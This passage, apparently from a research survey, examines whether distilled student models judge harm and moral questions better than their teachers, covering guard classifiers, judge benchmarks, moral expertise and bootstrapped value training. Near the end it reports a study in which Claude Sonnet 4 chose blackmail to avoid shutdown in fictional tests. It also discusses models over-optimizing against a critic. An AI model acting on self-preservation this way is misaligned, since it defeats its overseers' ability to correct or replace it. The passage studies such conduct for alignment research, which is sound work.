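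A better cut-off can raise F1 without any improvement in judgment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a model that scores each response for harm catches 190 of them with 110 false alarms, for an F1 of 76%. If a stricter cut-off catches 170 with 40 false alarms, F1 rises to 83%, although the model ranks the responses in the same order. A student trained on labelled examples learns roughly how harmful a response must be for the annotators to label it harmful, whereas a general model has to infer this from a prompt.

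### Applying a rubric and judging better

Agreement with the human labels in these tests measures how well a model applies someone's rules. HarmBench's criteria count malicious code as a success for the attacker even if the code doesn't run, because the chatbot tried to comply. They exclude very short responses and harmful responses that are off-topic. A thoughtful person who had never read the criteria would label some of these cases differently, but a student can match the labels by learning the conventions.

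This kind of consistency is useful to a company that moderates millions of messages and needs similar cases to get the same label. A small model with fixed parameters is also cheap to run and doesn't change when a vendor updates its service. But a student could apply a bad policy just as consistently. To show that it judges better than its teacher, researchers would have to give the teacher the same written policy and examples, and test both on cases that the policy doesn't settle. They could also change a rule, for example by no longer counting code that doesn't run, and see which model adapts.

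Of the three, Prometheus's results on the helpful, honest and harmless answers are the closest to a test of normative judgment without a detailed rubric. Training on GPT-4's feedback raised overall accuracy on these answers from 73.8% to 79.2%, but accuracy on the harmlessness questions fell from 87.9% to 82.8%. Although the fall is only three pairs of answers, there is no sign that learning to grade improved the student's judgment of harm.

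Prometheus also relied on reference answers, which may not be available for moral questions. Each training example included an answer worth 5 out of 5, so the student could grade partly by comparison. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version without these answers, its correlation with the intended scores on unfamiliar rubrics fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Grading responses to a moral dilemma this way requires someone to decide first what the best response is.

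### Small specialists and newer general models

Later guards are much smaller than WildGuard, and general models have improved too. The table gives F1 scores on two older sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.3 | 70.5 | Rao and colleagues |
| WildGuard, 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | Rao and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 74.7 | 78.8 | Pham and colleagues |
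| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 79.9 | 82.9 | OpenAI |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0 | 79.8 | OpenAI |

The figures come from *WildGuard*, *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a written policy before they classify a text. The three papers used different prompts and policies, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, WildGuard's small lead over GPT-4 does not extend to newer general models, and a guard with under a billion parameters scores within about 6 points of gpt-5-thinking.

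In another internal OpenAI test, models had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model scored 43.6%, up from 32.1% before its specialized training, and gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The training therefore brought a small model level with a much larger one at following OpenAI's policies. OpenAI doesn't describe gpt-5-thinking as the small model's teacher, so this result doesn't show a student catching up with its own teacher. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than models that reason from the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends reasoning from the policy where rules change quickly, where a domain is too nuanced for small classifiers, or where developers have too few examples.

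Progress has been slower on detecting harmful responses. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 82.4 for WildGuard, 82.7 for its own small model and 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Newer guards mostly perform about as well as older ones but use less compute.

Specialized judge models have done worse than guards. Kim, Suk and colleagues wrote in *Prometheus 2* (2024) that scores from earlier open judges differed significantly from people's. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges excelled on tests resembling their training data but could not serve as a general replacement for GPT-4. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), every specialized model, including Prometheus 2 and several guards, was worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size, at applying custom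 criteria.

More favourably, *FairJudge* (2026) reports that its trained judges, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, clearly beat general models of similar size at matching human labels. But *JudgePanel* (2026) finds no consistent advantage for specialists. One 8-billion-parameter judge scored 88.4% on RewardBench, compared with 84.5% for the general model Llama 3.3 70B. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the judge scored 55.8% and Llama 63.1%. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives the newer general model Kimi K3 two JudgeBench scores, 80.5% and 93.5%, both far higher than either of those.

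A small model may not need special training to judge well when it can check the answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the correct verdict 89.6% of the time. The best small judges scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on a test of common sense. Moral questions are more like the common-sense test, because a judge can't verify their answers by calculation.

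### Unfamiliar policies and formats

Pham and colleagues tested guards on three tasks that differ from ordinary chatbot moderation. ATBench contains records of AI agents using tools. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the guard must decide whether behaviour breaks a stated policy. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
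| AgentDoG, 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

AgentDoG and PolicyGuard each beat GPT-5.2 on the task they were built for, but PolicyGuard failed almost completely on agent records. Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 on WildGuard's test prompts but was nearly useless on two of these tasks. Pham and colleagues made UniGuard by training Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a conversation and two kinds of agent record. UniGuard did far better than Qwen3Guard on all three tasks and almost as well on the old ones, so some of the failures came from unfamiliar formats rather than an inability to recognize harm.

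New rules are difficult for general models too. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy, and asked which rules the conversation violated. GPT-5.5 did best of 10 general models and 5 guard models. It named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, in 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and in 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. One misjudged rule makes the whole answer wrong, and the policies average about 21 rules. If errors were independent, 54.0% would correspond to judging each rule correctly about 97% of the time, and 12.9% to about 91%.

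### Other languages, disguised requests and disputed cases

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages for a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters, compared with 78.1 for the best competitor. Its training data consisted of about a million conversations in the same 17 languages. The result shows that a small guard can learn many languages, but not that one trained in English would apply its policy equally well in a language it wasn't trained on.

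The same study found a serious shortcut in an English guard. Nearly all the harmful responses in its first training set were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well by judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Yet its average F1 on six standard benchmarks was 72.8. Further training on examples designed to break the shortcut raised the average F1 to 83.6.

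Disguising requests lowered WildGuard's F1 less than GPT-4's when the models classified prompts (6.2 points versus 11.8), but more when they classified the responses to those prompts (13.1 versus 7.7). WildGuard had trained on disguised examples for both tasks, so that training alone doesn't explain why it held up better than GPT-4 on only one of them. Its test prompts came from the same process as its training prompts, so the results provide little evidence of how it would handle tricks that attackers invent later.

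Disagreement among annotators limits what any of these scores can show. In WildGuard's test set, agreement on whether responses were harmful had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. With three annotators and two labels, they would split 2–1 on about 24% of items if a fifth of all their individual labels were "harmful", and on about 38% if half were. Rao and colleagues used the majority label, then ran GPT-4 on the test set and re-examined the items where it disagreed with that label. This may have caught mistakes, but checking only those items could also have moved the labels towards the teacher's judgments.

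The 1.9-point gap between WildGuard and GPT-4 on these responses is small compared with the share of items on which annotators disagreed. A student could close this gap by agreeing with the majority more often on disputed items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses a better method to evaluate judges of software tasks. It groups items by how much human raters agreed and compares each judge with a human baseline within each group. For harm classifiers, this would separate errors on clear cases from choices between views that people hold.

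## Whose judgment sets the standard

Researchers can score a harm classifier against a written policy. Most moral questions have no agreed policy, so whether a student has surpassed its teacher depends on whose judgment the comparison uses.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses whether a patient's history of substance abuse should affect their place on a waiting list for a donor organ. Suppose the teacher's answer is no and the student's is yes. If 60% of the public would answer yes and most medical ethicists would answer no, the student has improved on the teacher by the standard of majority opinion but become worse by the standard of expert opinion. Either group might adopt the other's view after hearing the arguments. And if the hospital has promised to rank patients only by medical need, following the student's answer would break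 that promise, regardless of anyone's opinion of the answer.

### Majority opinion

A majority can be more reliable than its members. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each of n people independently has the same chance p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 2% of the time, and adding people lowers that further.

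Schuster and Kilov compare this with face recognition. A system can learn to identify blurry pictures of Barack Obama from people's labels on clear ones, and researchers can check its answers against pictures whose subject they know. Labellers who have never seen Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, can't teach it to recognize him. A moral question on which most people share a prejudice is like the pictures of Rudd, except that nobody can check the answer independently. If most people were wrong to think that self-driving cars should endanger the old to protect the young, a student that agreed with them more often than its teacher did would judge that question worse than its teacher.

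The majority standard also ignores how large the majority is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with Reddit users on 1,618 personal dilemmas. It measured the gap between the share of users and the share of a model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable. For the best GPT models, from 2024 and early 2025, the gap averaged 25 percentage points, rising to about 34 where users were almost evenly divided. A model that always gave the majority's answer would do even worse on those dilemmas. If users split 55 to 45, its gap would be 45 points, although it would score perfectly under the majority standard.

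People sometimes accept a majority's decision without thinking it right, as the losing side does after an election. Schuster and Kilov argue that training on crowdworkers' judgments doesn't justify this kind of acceptance, because the workers don't debate the policy that the system will learn and can't know how their answers will affect it. Kaleido's training resembles a vote even less, because a model wrote the answers it learned from.

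The result also depends on which population supplies the majority. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) asked 112 people in seven countries, and five models, about 56 values in settings such as health care. Agreement was lowest in India for every model, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged an F1 of 0.529 across countries. With 16 participants per country, this is weak evidence about national opinion. The score is also hard to interpret, because they coded "disagree" as 1. If they calculated F1 in the usual way, it measures only how well a model's rejections match people's. For example, if people reject 5 of the 56 values and a model rejects the same 5 and 10 more, the two agree on 82% of the values but F1 is 0.5.

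*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 countries, but its "values" are mostly qualities of a good chatbot reply, such as fluency and creativity, and GPT-4o wrote its reference answers. GPT-4o saw each user's stated preferences when it wrote those answers but not when it took the test, where it scored 5.6% for Brazil and 0% for Honduras. *MVPBench* reports that fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 2 models from 44% to over 99%. A small model can therefore score far above the model that wrote the answer key without having better judgment.

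### Expert opinion

People defer to pilots and surgeons because they have good reason to think these experts know better. Moral deference means doing the same on questions of right and wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without that knowledge and time. By this standard, a student improves if its answers move closer to the ones such people give.

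Schuster and Kilov object that the supposed experts disagree about particular cases, general principles and even what morality is. Moral philosophers have no test that could settle their disagreements the way a biopsy can when two dermatologists disagree about a mole. MedEthEx, an early system, avoided the problem by learning from a single medical ethicist, who scored each case on four duties. It could predict that ethicist's advice, but it had no way to learn from two ethicists who disagreed. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals to improve people's morals through AI assume that moral expertise exists and that developers can put it into a machine.

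Even if moral experts exist, other people may not recognize them. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, members of the public compared answers by professional philosophers with answers by non-experts, and rated the philosophers no higher on any of five skills. Perhaps philosophers are no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps they are better and untrained raters can't tell. The researchers may also have narrowed the gap by using the best of about five non-expert answers to each case but the best of only three by philosophers.

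This makes it hard to interpret studies in which people rate AI advice above a human's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, one explanation was by GPT-4 and the other was by students in an introductory philosophy course. Participants who didn't know this rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. GPT-4's explanations were also about 25% longer, even though the researchers had told it to be brief. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

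*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* (The Decoder) reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

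In another test, described by Knowledge at Wharton, researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. The raters included 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, as well as business students and people recruited online. Those who saw both Appiah's advice and GPT-4's couldn't tell them apart. So with the style matched, raters with some claim to expertise rated GPT-4 about as highly as Appiah. *A moral Turing test* (2026) also found no overall preference between human and AI justifications, though it used GPT-3.5 models that were years out of date.

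All these studies measure perceived expertise, as Kaleido's win rates do. *MoReBench*'s rubrics come closer to an expert standard. A score against them depends less on a rater's general impression, but it still depends on which philosophers wrote the rubrics.

### Agreement after argument

Opinions can change when people examine them. The philosopher John Rawls described how people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. For example, a person who believes that hospitals should ignore how patients became ill might notice that she would still put a careful patient ahead of a reckless one, and give up one of the two beliefs.

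By this standard, a student improves on its teacher if people would prefer its answers after hearing the arguments and thinking them through. A model could be right when both the public and the experts are wrong. For example, ValuePrism includes the situation of sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law required the return of people who had escaped slavery. Many respected people of the time would have objected to a model that gave great weight to the fugitive's freedom, but their view has not survived scrutiny.

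One difficulty is that people who start from different convictions may reach different but coherent equilibria. Someone can also make a prejudice coherent by adjusting everything else to fit it. And if a persuasive model presents the arguments, people may end up agreeing with whatever it defends, which is a practical concern given the high ratings for GPT-4o's advice.

Kaleido's raters worked under nearly opposite conditions, since they were told not to overthink. Researchers could come closer to the standard by having raters read short human-written arguments for and against each disputed consideration, discuss them, and then rate the lists again. If the student's lead grew, that would be better evidence of its judgment than the original votes.

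### Consistency with stated principles

Researchers can check a model for consistency without agreeing on the right answers, by changing a morally irrelevant detail and seeing whether the model's answer changes too. Delphi, the model trained on human verdicts, did badly on such checks. Schuster and Kilov cite its verdict that genocide is wrong but "okay" if it creates jobs.

Newer models have subtler inconsistencies. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people do. Unlike people, the models also systematically favored either "yes" or "no" as an answer. A model with this bias can give opposite advice on the same act when a user rephrases the question.

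Removing such a bias is a clear improvement, but a model can also easily meet the standard without judging well. A student that always gives its teacher's most common answer is more consistent than a teacher whose answers vary, even on questions where that answer is wrong. A model can also apply a cruel principle with perfect consistency. Stated principles also leave many cases open. For example, a hospital that ranks patients only by medical need still has to choose between two patients who need the same liver equally.

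### Two surveys of ValuePrism

In two studies, Sorensen and colleagues asked people about GPT-4's considerations. The results of both were favourable overall, but the studies addressed different questions.

| | Quality check | Opinion survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three crowdworkers per situation | 613 US participants, recruited for diversity |
| Situations | About 3,000 | 100 |
| Question about each item | Is it relevant, sensible and reasonable? | Do you personally agree with it? |
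| Favourable answers | 97% | 81% |
| Question about omissions | Optional tick-box and text field | Direct question about unrepresented views |
| Reported omissions | 0.35% | 30% |

Raters in the quality check were told to accept an item they disagreed with if someone else could find it reasonable, so the check tested whether GPT-4's considerations were plausible. The opinion survey was a harder test because it measured whether participants shared them. A careful quality rater could have accepted both the claim that respect for nature counts against killing a potato to save a frog and the claim that a duty of gratitude might lead tenants to tip their landlord, but only 24% of survey participants agreed with the first and only 8% with the second.

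The true rate of omissions is probably between 0.35% and 30%. The lower figure comes from quality raters, who could easily skip the question. If it refers to each rater's response to each situation, it amounts to only about 30 suggestions. The higher figure comes from the opinion survey, where participants had to answer a direct question. Many wrote "Yes" without naming what was missing, and others gave replies such as "do what is correct", which isn't a specific value, right or duty. Sorensen and colleagues took this as a sign that their framework doesn't accommodate every perspective.

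After correcting for the 32 tests they ran, they found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups in agreement or in reports of missing perspectives. This is some evidence against very large differences in average agreement. Black participants agreed with 82% of items and white participants with 81%, and the published standard errors imply that a gap of more than about 9 points would probably have been detected. The survey may have been able to detect smaller gaps, because those standard errors are the size expected if each person had given one yes-or-no answer, and each person gave dozens.

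The result means little for smaller groups. The paper reports 613 participants, but its breakdowns by age, gender, religion and politics each add up to 468, and the religion breakdown includes only three Hindus and two Muslims. The 35 bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight participants. That gap is about three standard errors and deserves a larger study, but with so many groups to compare, it could still be chance.

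Similar averages can also hide opposite opinions. Liberals agreed with 83% of items and conservatives with 80%, but not always with the same ones. Sixteen of 17 liberals and 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life supports sheltering the fugitive in 1851. Eight of 9 conservatives but only 4 of 16 liberals agreed that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility. Sorensen and colleagues chose these items because they were among the most divisive, so chance probably exaggerates the gaps. Still, a test of average agreement would not detect such differences even if they were real and common.

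### Considerations that nobody mentions

Suppose GPT-4 never lists the duty from the earlier example, to consult one's grandparents before marrying. Kaleido would seldom propose it either, so the omission wouldn't favour either system in a head-to-head comparison, even if a rater noticed it.

Asking people what is missing can reveal the gap only if someone thinks of the duty. If 2% of the population would think of it, there is a 6% chance that at least one of the three raters in the quality check would, and about a 60% chance that at least one of the roughly 45 people who judged each item in the opinion survey would. Both figures are probably too high, because participants read GPT-4's list first, which may have steered their thinking. If only people outside the United States would think of the duty, a US survey of any size would miss it.

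Later research that uses Kaleido can have the same gap. Russo and colleagues found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values mentioned in models' explanations but only 35.2% of those in people's. They used Kaleido to extract the values from both, so they would have missed any value people mentioned that Kaleido doesn't recognize. The range of human values may therefore be even wider than the study reports.

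### Naming considerations and weighing them

People who disagree about the organ waiting list could all name the same considerations, such as medical need, the chance of success, personal responsibility and equal treatment. They disagree because they weigh these differently. Kaleido's raters compared only which considerations each system listed, so its win over GPT-4 does not show that it weighs them better.

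*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* shows how differently models can weigh the same considerations, even when they come from the same company. Researchers asked two OpenAI models from 2024 for advice on two dilemmas, 1,000 times each. One was whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. The other was whether to stop the trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge. GPT-4o said yes 0% of the time and o1-mini 40.1%. Both dilemmas state plainly what is at stake, so the models are unlikely to have differed because one of them overlooked something.

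Kilov and colleagues had raters score identifying a dilemma's features separately from weighing them. On published dilemmas, GPT-4o beat non-experts at both. On the new cases with irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores correspond to winning only about 41% of comparisons with non-experts on identifying and 42% on weighing. The weighing score depends partly on the identifying score, because a model can weigh only the features it has found. Kilov and colleagues therefore recommend giving every system the same input at each stage.

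Kaleido's verdicts on whether acts are good, bad or neutral come closest to testing how it weighs considerations. These verdicts were weak partly because of where the system drew the lines between the three categories. When Sorensen and colleagues adjusted the lines for each set of human verdicts, agreement on the hardest set rose from 48% to 63%, but Kaleido still trailed Delphi by 8 to 15 points on all four sets. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-4, so the study gives no evidence on whether the student weighs considerations better or worse than its teacher.

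## Repeated rounds: learning values from a model's own outputs

If a student judges better than its teacher, it could label the training data for a second student, which could then label data for a third. Bootstrapped value learning improves a model's values in this way, using judgments from models instead of people. Whether it works depends on why the first student was better, because some possible causes can help only once.

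### Removing random error twice

In the earlier example, a teacher scored 62% at labelling considerations, and a student that always gave the teacher's most probable label scored 80%. Suppose a second student trains on the first student's labels. The first student gives each case the same label every time, so there is no random error left to remove. The second student also scores 80% and gets the same 20% of cases wrong.

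A real student may remove only part of the random error. Suppose each student squares its teacher's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose also that in the cases where the first teacher is usually wrong, that teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.3 and the two wrong labels 0.6 and 0.1.

| Model | Right label, cases usually right | Likeliest wrong label, cases usually wrong | Overall score |
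|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| First student | 84% | 78% | 71% |
| Second student | 97% | 94% | 79% |
| Third student | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

The total gain is still 18 points, but it now takes three rounds. On the questions the third student gets wrong, the probability of the systematic error rises over those rounds from 60% to over 99%.

Training can also add errors. If each student consistently gets wrong 2% of the cases its teacher had right, and corrects none, the score falls from 80% to 78.4% and then 76.8%. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes that errors from earlier generations can persist through later ones in this way. To get past 80%, a student needs some information about which of its confident answers are wrong.

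### Four students and a critic trained on human labels

Rao and colleagues trained students to write contexts that make an act more or less acceptable, and used human judgments to select the training data. GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts for 60,000 everyday acts. Crowdworkers judged about 20,000 such contexts, with three judgments each, and a critic learned to predict the majority vote. The first student, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model, trained on the 85,000 contexts that the critic accepted.

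GPT-3 generated nothing more after that. Each later student trained mainly on filtered contexts that earlier students had generated. The table shows the percentage of each model's most likely contexts that the critic and human raters accepted.

| Model | Critic | Raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53 | 56 | −3 |
| First student, no critic | 60 | 51 | +9 |
| First student | 68 | 54 | +14 |
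| Second student | 75 | 60 | +15 |
| Third student | 79 | 62 | +17 |
| Final student | 86 | 71 | +15 |

The first student did not beat its teacher, with or without the critic. Later students did, and the final one led GPT-3 by 15 points. Its contexts also changed the acts' acceptability more strongly, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.37 for GPT-3 on a scale where a significant change is 1 and a slight one is 0.5.

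The smaller differences are less certain. Raters judged 1,000 contexts when they checked the final dataset, and with samples of that size for each model, a gap of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. GPT-3's lead over the first student and the third student's lead over the second are both that small.

It is also unclear how much the repetition helped. Rao and colleagues trained another model on the same acts as the third student and for as many steps, but the first student wrote all its new training contexts in a single round. Raters accepted 62% of the contexts from each model, although the critic scored the single-round model 4 points lower. When each model wrote ten contexts per act, the third student produced slightly more valid ones (6.26 versus 6.01).

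The largest gain, from 62% to 71%, came when the researchers used the critic to filter more strictly. They pooled the contexts from every round, added contexts for 94,000 more acts, and kept only those the critic scored above 0.96. The improvement therefore most likely came from the human labels used to train the critic, which the rounds applied to more text.

Some of GPT-3's tendencies probably remained after the repeated rounds. When Rao and colleagues prompted the final student for contexts that would make a lack of free speech less acceptable in various countries, it generated "in a workplace setting" for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but different answers for China, India and Russia. They suspect that the student inherited a Western bias from GPT-3. A critic can't remove such a bias if the people who labelled its training data share it.

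### The gap between the critic and the raters

From GPT-3 to the final student, the score from the critic rose by 33 points and the score from the raters rose by 15. A model over-optimizes against a critic when it learns to score well with the critic in ways that don't satisfy the people the critic stands in for.

Suppose half of a model's contexts are valid, 40% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong in a way the critic can't detect. The critic accepts 90% of the valid contexts, none of the plainly wrong ones and all of the undetectable ones. A student that reproduces the accepted contexts is valid 82% of the time, up from 50%. If the critic filters that student's output the same way, the next student is valid 80% of the time, and the one after that 78%. The critic's acceptance rate rises from 55% to 92% and stays there, so the decline isn't visible in its scores.

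Rao and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. The gap was already 9 points for the student trained on unfiltered data, which had not been optimized against the critic. The critic was trained on GPT-3's contexts, so it may have been worse at spotting a smaller model's mistakes. Filtering then widened the gap to 14 points, but later rounds hardly changed it. From the first student to the final one, the critic's score rose by 18 points and the raters' by 17, so nearly all of that gain was real.

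The critic was also less reliable than its test accuracy of 86% suggests. About 75% of the labelled contexts were valid, so accepting everything would have been right that often on the full set. The test kept only contexts on which all three workers agreed, which are easier to judge. Raters accepted 85.9% of the contexts in the final dataset, all of which had critic scores above 0.96.

The critic's errors matter for the claim that the final student outperforms GPT-4. The critic accepted 86% of the student's contexts and 77% of GPT-4's, but human raters did not compare the two. If the critic underrated GPT-4 by 3 points, as it did GPT-3, human raters would have accepted about 80% of GPT-4's contexts and 71% of the student's. If it overrated GPT-4 by 15 points, as it did the student, the student would still lead by 9 points. The student had also trained on data that the critic selected, while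 GPT-4 answered a prompt written for GPT-3.

### Where repeated filtering leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) analyzes what happens when a model goes through many rounds of generating data, filtering it and retraining. In its linear regression setting, the model estimates a vector of true weights θ*. A verifier, which plays the same role as a critic, has its own estimate θ_c of those weights and rejects any data point too far from what θ_c predicts.

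Filtering reduces the random error in the estimate but pulls it towards the verifier's view. Yi and colleagues prove that, with enough data in each round, the estimate converges on θ_c, whatever the starting point. If each round multiplies the remaining distance by ρ, and random error is negligible, the estimate after k rounds is

$$\theta_k = \theta_c + \rho^k(\theta_0 - \theta_c)$$

Suppose the right weight for honesty in some decision is 1.0, the model's weight starts at 0.5, and the verifier's weight is 1.2. If each round halves the distance to the verifier, the model's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.85, 1.03, 1.11 and 1.16. Its error falls from 0.5 to about 0.03 in two rounds, then grows towards 0.2. With a stricter verifier, the weight still approaches 1.2, but faster. Without any verifier, more data can keep the errors bounded, but the estimate does not tend to improve.

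Experiments with real models gave similar results. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of its output. It reached an FID of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. A small language model that summarized news also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, it did not improve.

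Both verifiers had access to something close to the truth, either real images or human-written summaries. The critic in Rao and colleagues' study had the majority votes of crowdworkers. Yi and colleagues' argument implies that enough rounds with that critic would lead a model to the crowdworkers' majority opinion, including any flaws in it.

### Four ways to train on a model's judgments

Developers have several methods for training a model on model judgments, and each has a different source of new information.

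In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used to train its Claude models since 2023, the new information comes from written principles. In the method's original form, a model answers a request, criticizes its answer against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The model then trains on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become the reward for reinforcement learning. The principles are short, so the model interprets them mostly through what it learned from human text in pretraining. A principle such as "be fair" therefore adds little if the model's idea of fairness is wrong.

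That second stage is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, whether or not it uses a constitution. If a stronger model chooses between the answers, its choices give the weaker model information it lacks, as in ordinary distillation. If the same model writes and judges the answers, any gain has to come from the judge's instructions and the extra computation used to compare answers. As with filtering candidates, this helps when checking an answer is easier than writing one.

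A self-rewarding model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them against a rubric, and trains to prefer its highest-scoring answers. The next round uses the updated model as both writer and judge, so the judge can improve along with the writer, unlike a fixed critic. But after the first round, the only outside corrections to the judge come from the rubric and any human examples the developers keep in the training data. If the model gives higher scores to confident answers, it will learn to write more confidently and keep rewarding that confidence.

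Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, relies on extra computation. To amplify a model, a person or another copy of the model splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to many copies, and combines their answers. For a question about moving an elderly parent into care, separate copies might address the parent's wishes, the family's finances and the quality of the care home. A new model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with that model.

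Kaleido's full system is a small example of amplification. One could train a single-pass student on its lists and then give that student the same procedure, but further rounds would add little of what GPT-4 consistently omits. The rules of a game such as Go provide an outside check by settling who won, but for moral questions people have to supply that check.

### Current practice at Anthropic

Anthropic describes using a mixture of these methods. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude uses this document to write training conversations, produce answers that fit those values, and rank possible answers. Anthropic can then use the conversations, answers and rankings to train future versions.

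The principles also come partly from Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the text. People made the final decisions, but if Claude helped to phrase a principle, that principle may be less useful for correcting Claude's blind spots.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well such data works. It studies fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of tests.

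Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had refused similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers had selected these transcripts using a language model as a judge. Selecting them with the preference model, which normally supplies the reward in Claude's training, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these situations. If so, it could not correct the same weakness in Claude.

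A different dataset, in which users face the ethical dilemma and Claude advises them, worked much better. Claude wrote and improved the users' questions, drafted answers, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this data reduced the rate of unethical choices to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewriting step.

Here a model trained on its own rewritten answers behaved much better than before. Removing random error can't explain this, because selecting good behaviour had helped so little. The constitution specified which standard to apply, and rewriting gave the model a second chance to apply it. Claude had evidently learned a good deal about how to act well that it was not using.

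But the tests involved acts like blackmail and sabotage, which almost everyone condemns, so they don't show that the same method would improve a model's judgment where thoughtful people disagree. A better test score also may not mean better behaviour elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on scenarios resembling the test, its score improved, but its behaviour in separate automated audits did not.

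Other researchers have put the explanations before the examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two identical models learned the same preferences about cheese. Beforehand, one read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other read documents that attributed them to affordability. The examples fit both explanations, so a model could learn what to prefer in a new case only from the documents. Written reasons can thus supply information that more labels of the same kind would not.

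### Losing rare considerations

Training repeatedly on generated data can also make a model worse, a problem known as model collapse. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), early studies of models trained on their own output found that rare content disappeared before quality declined.

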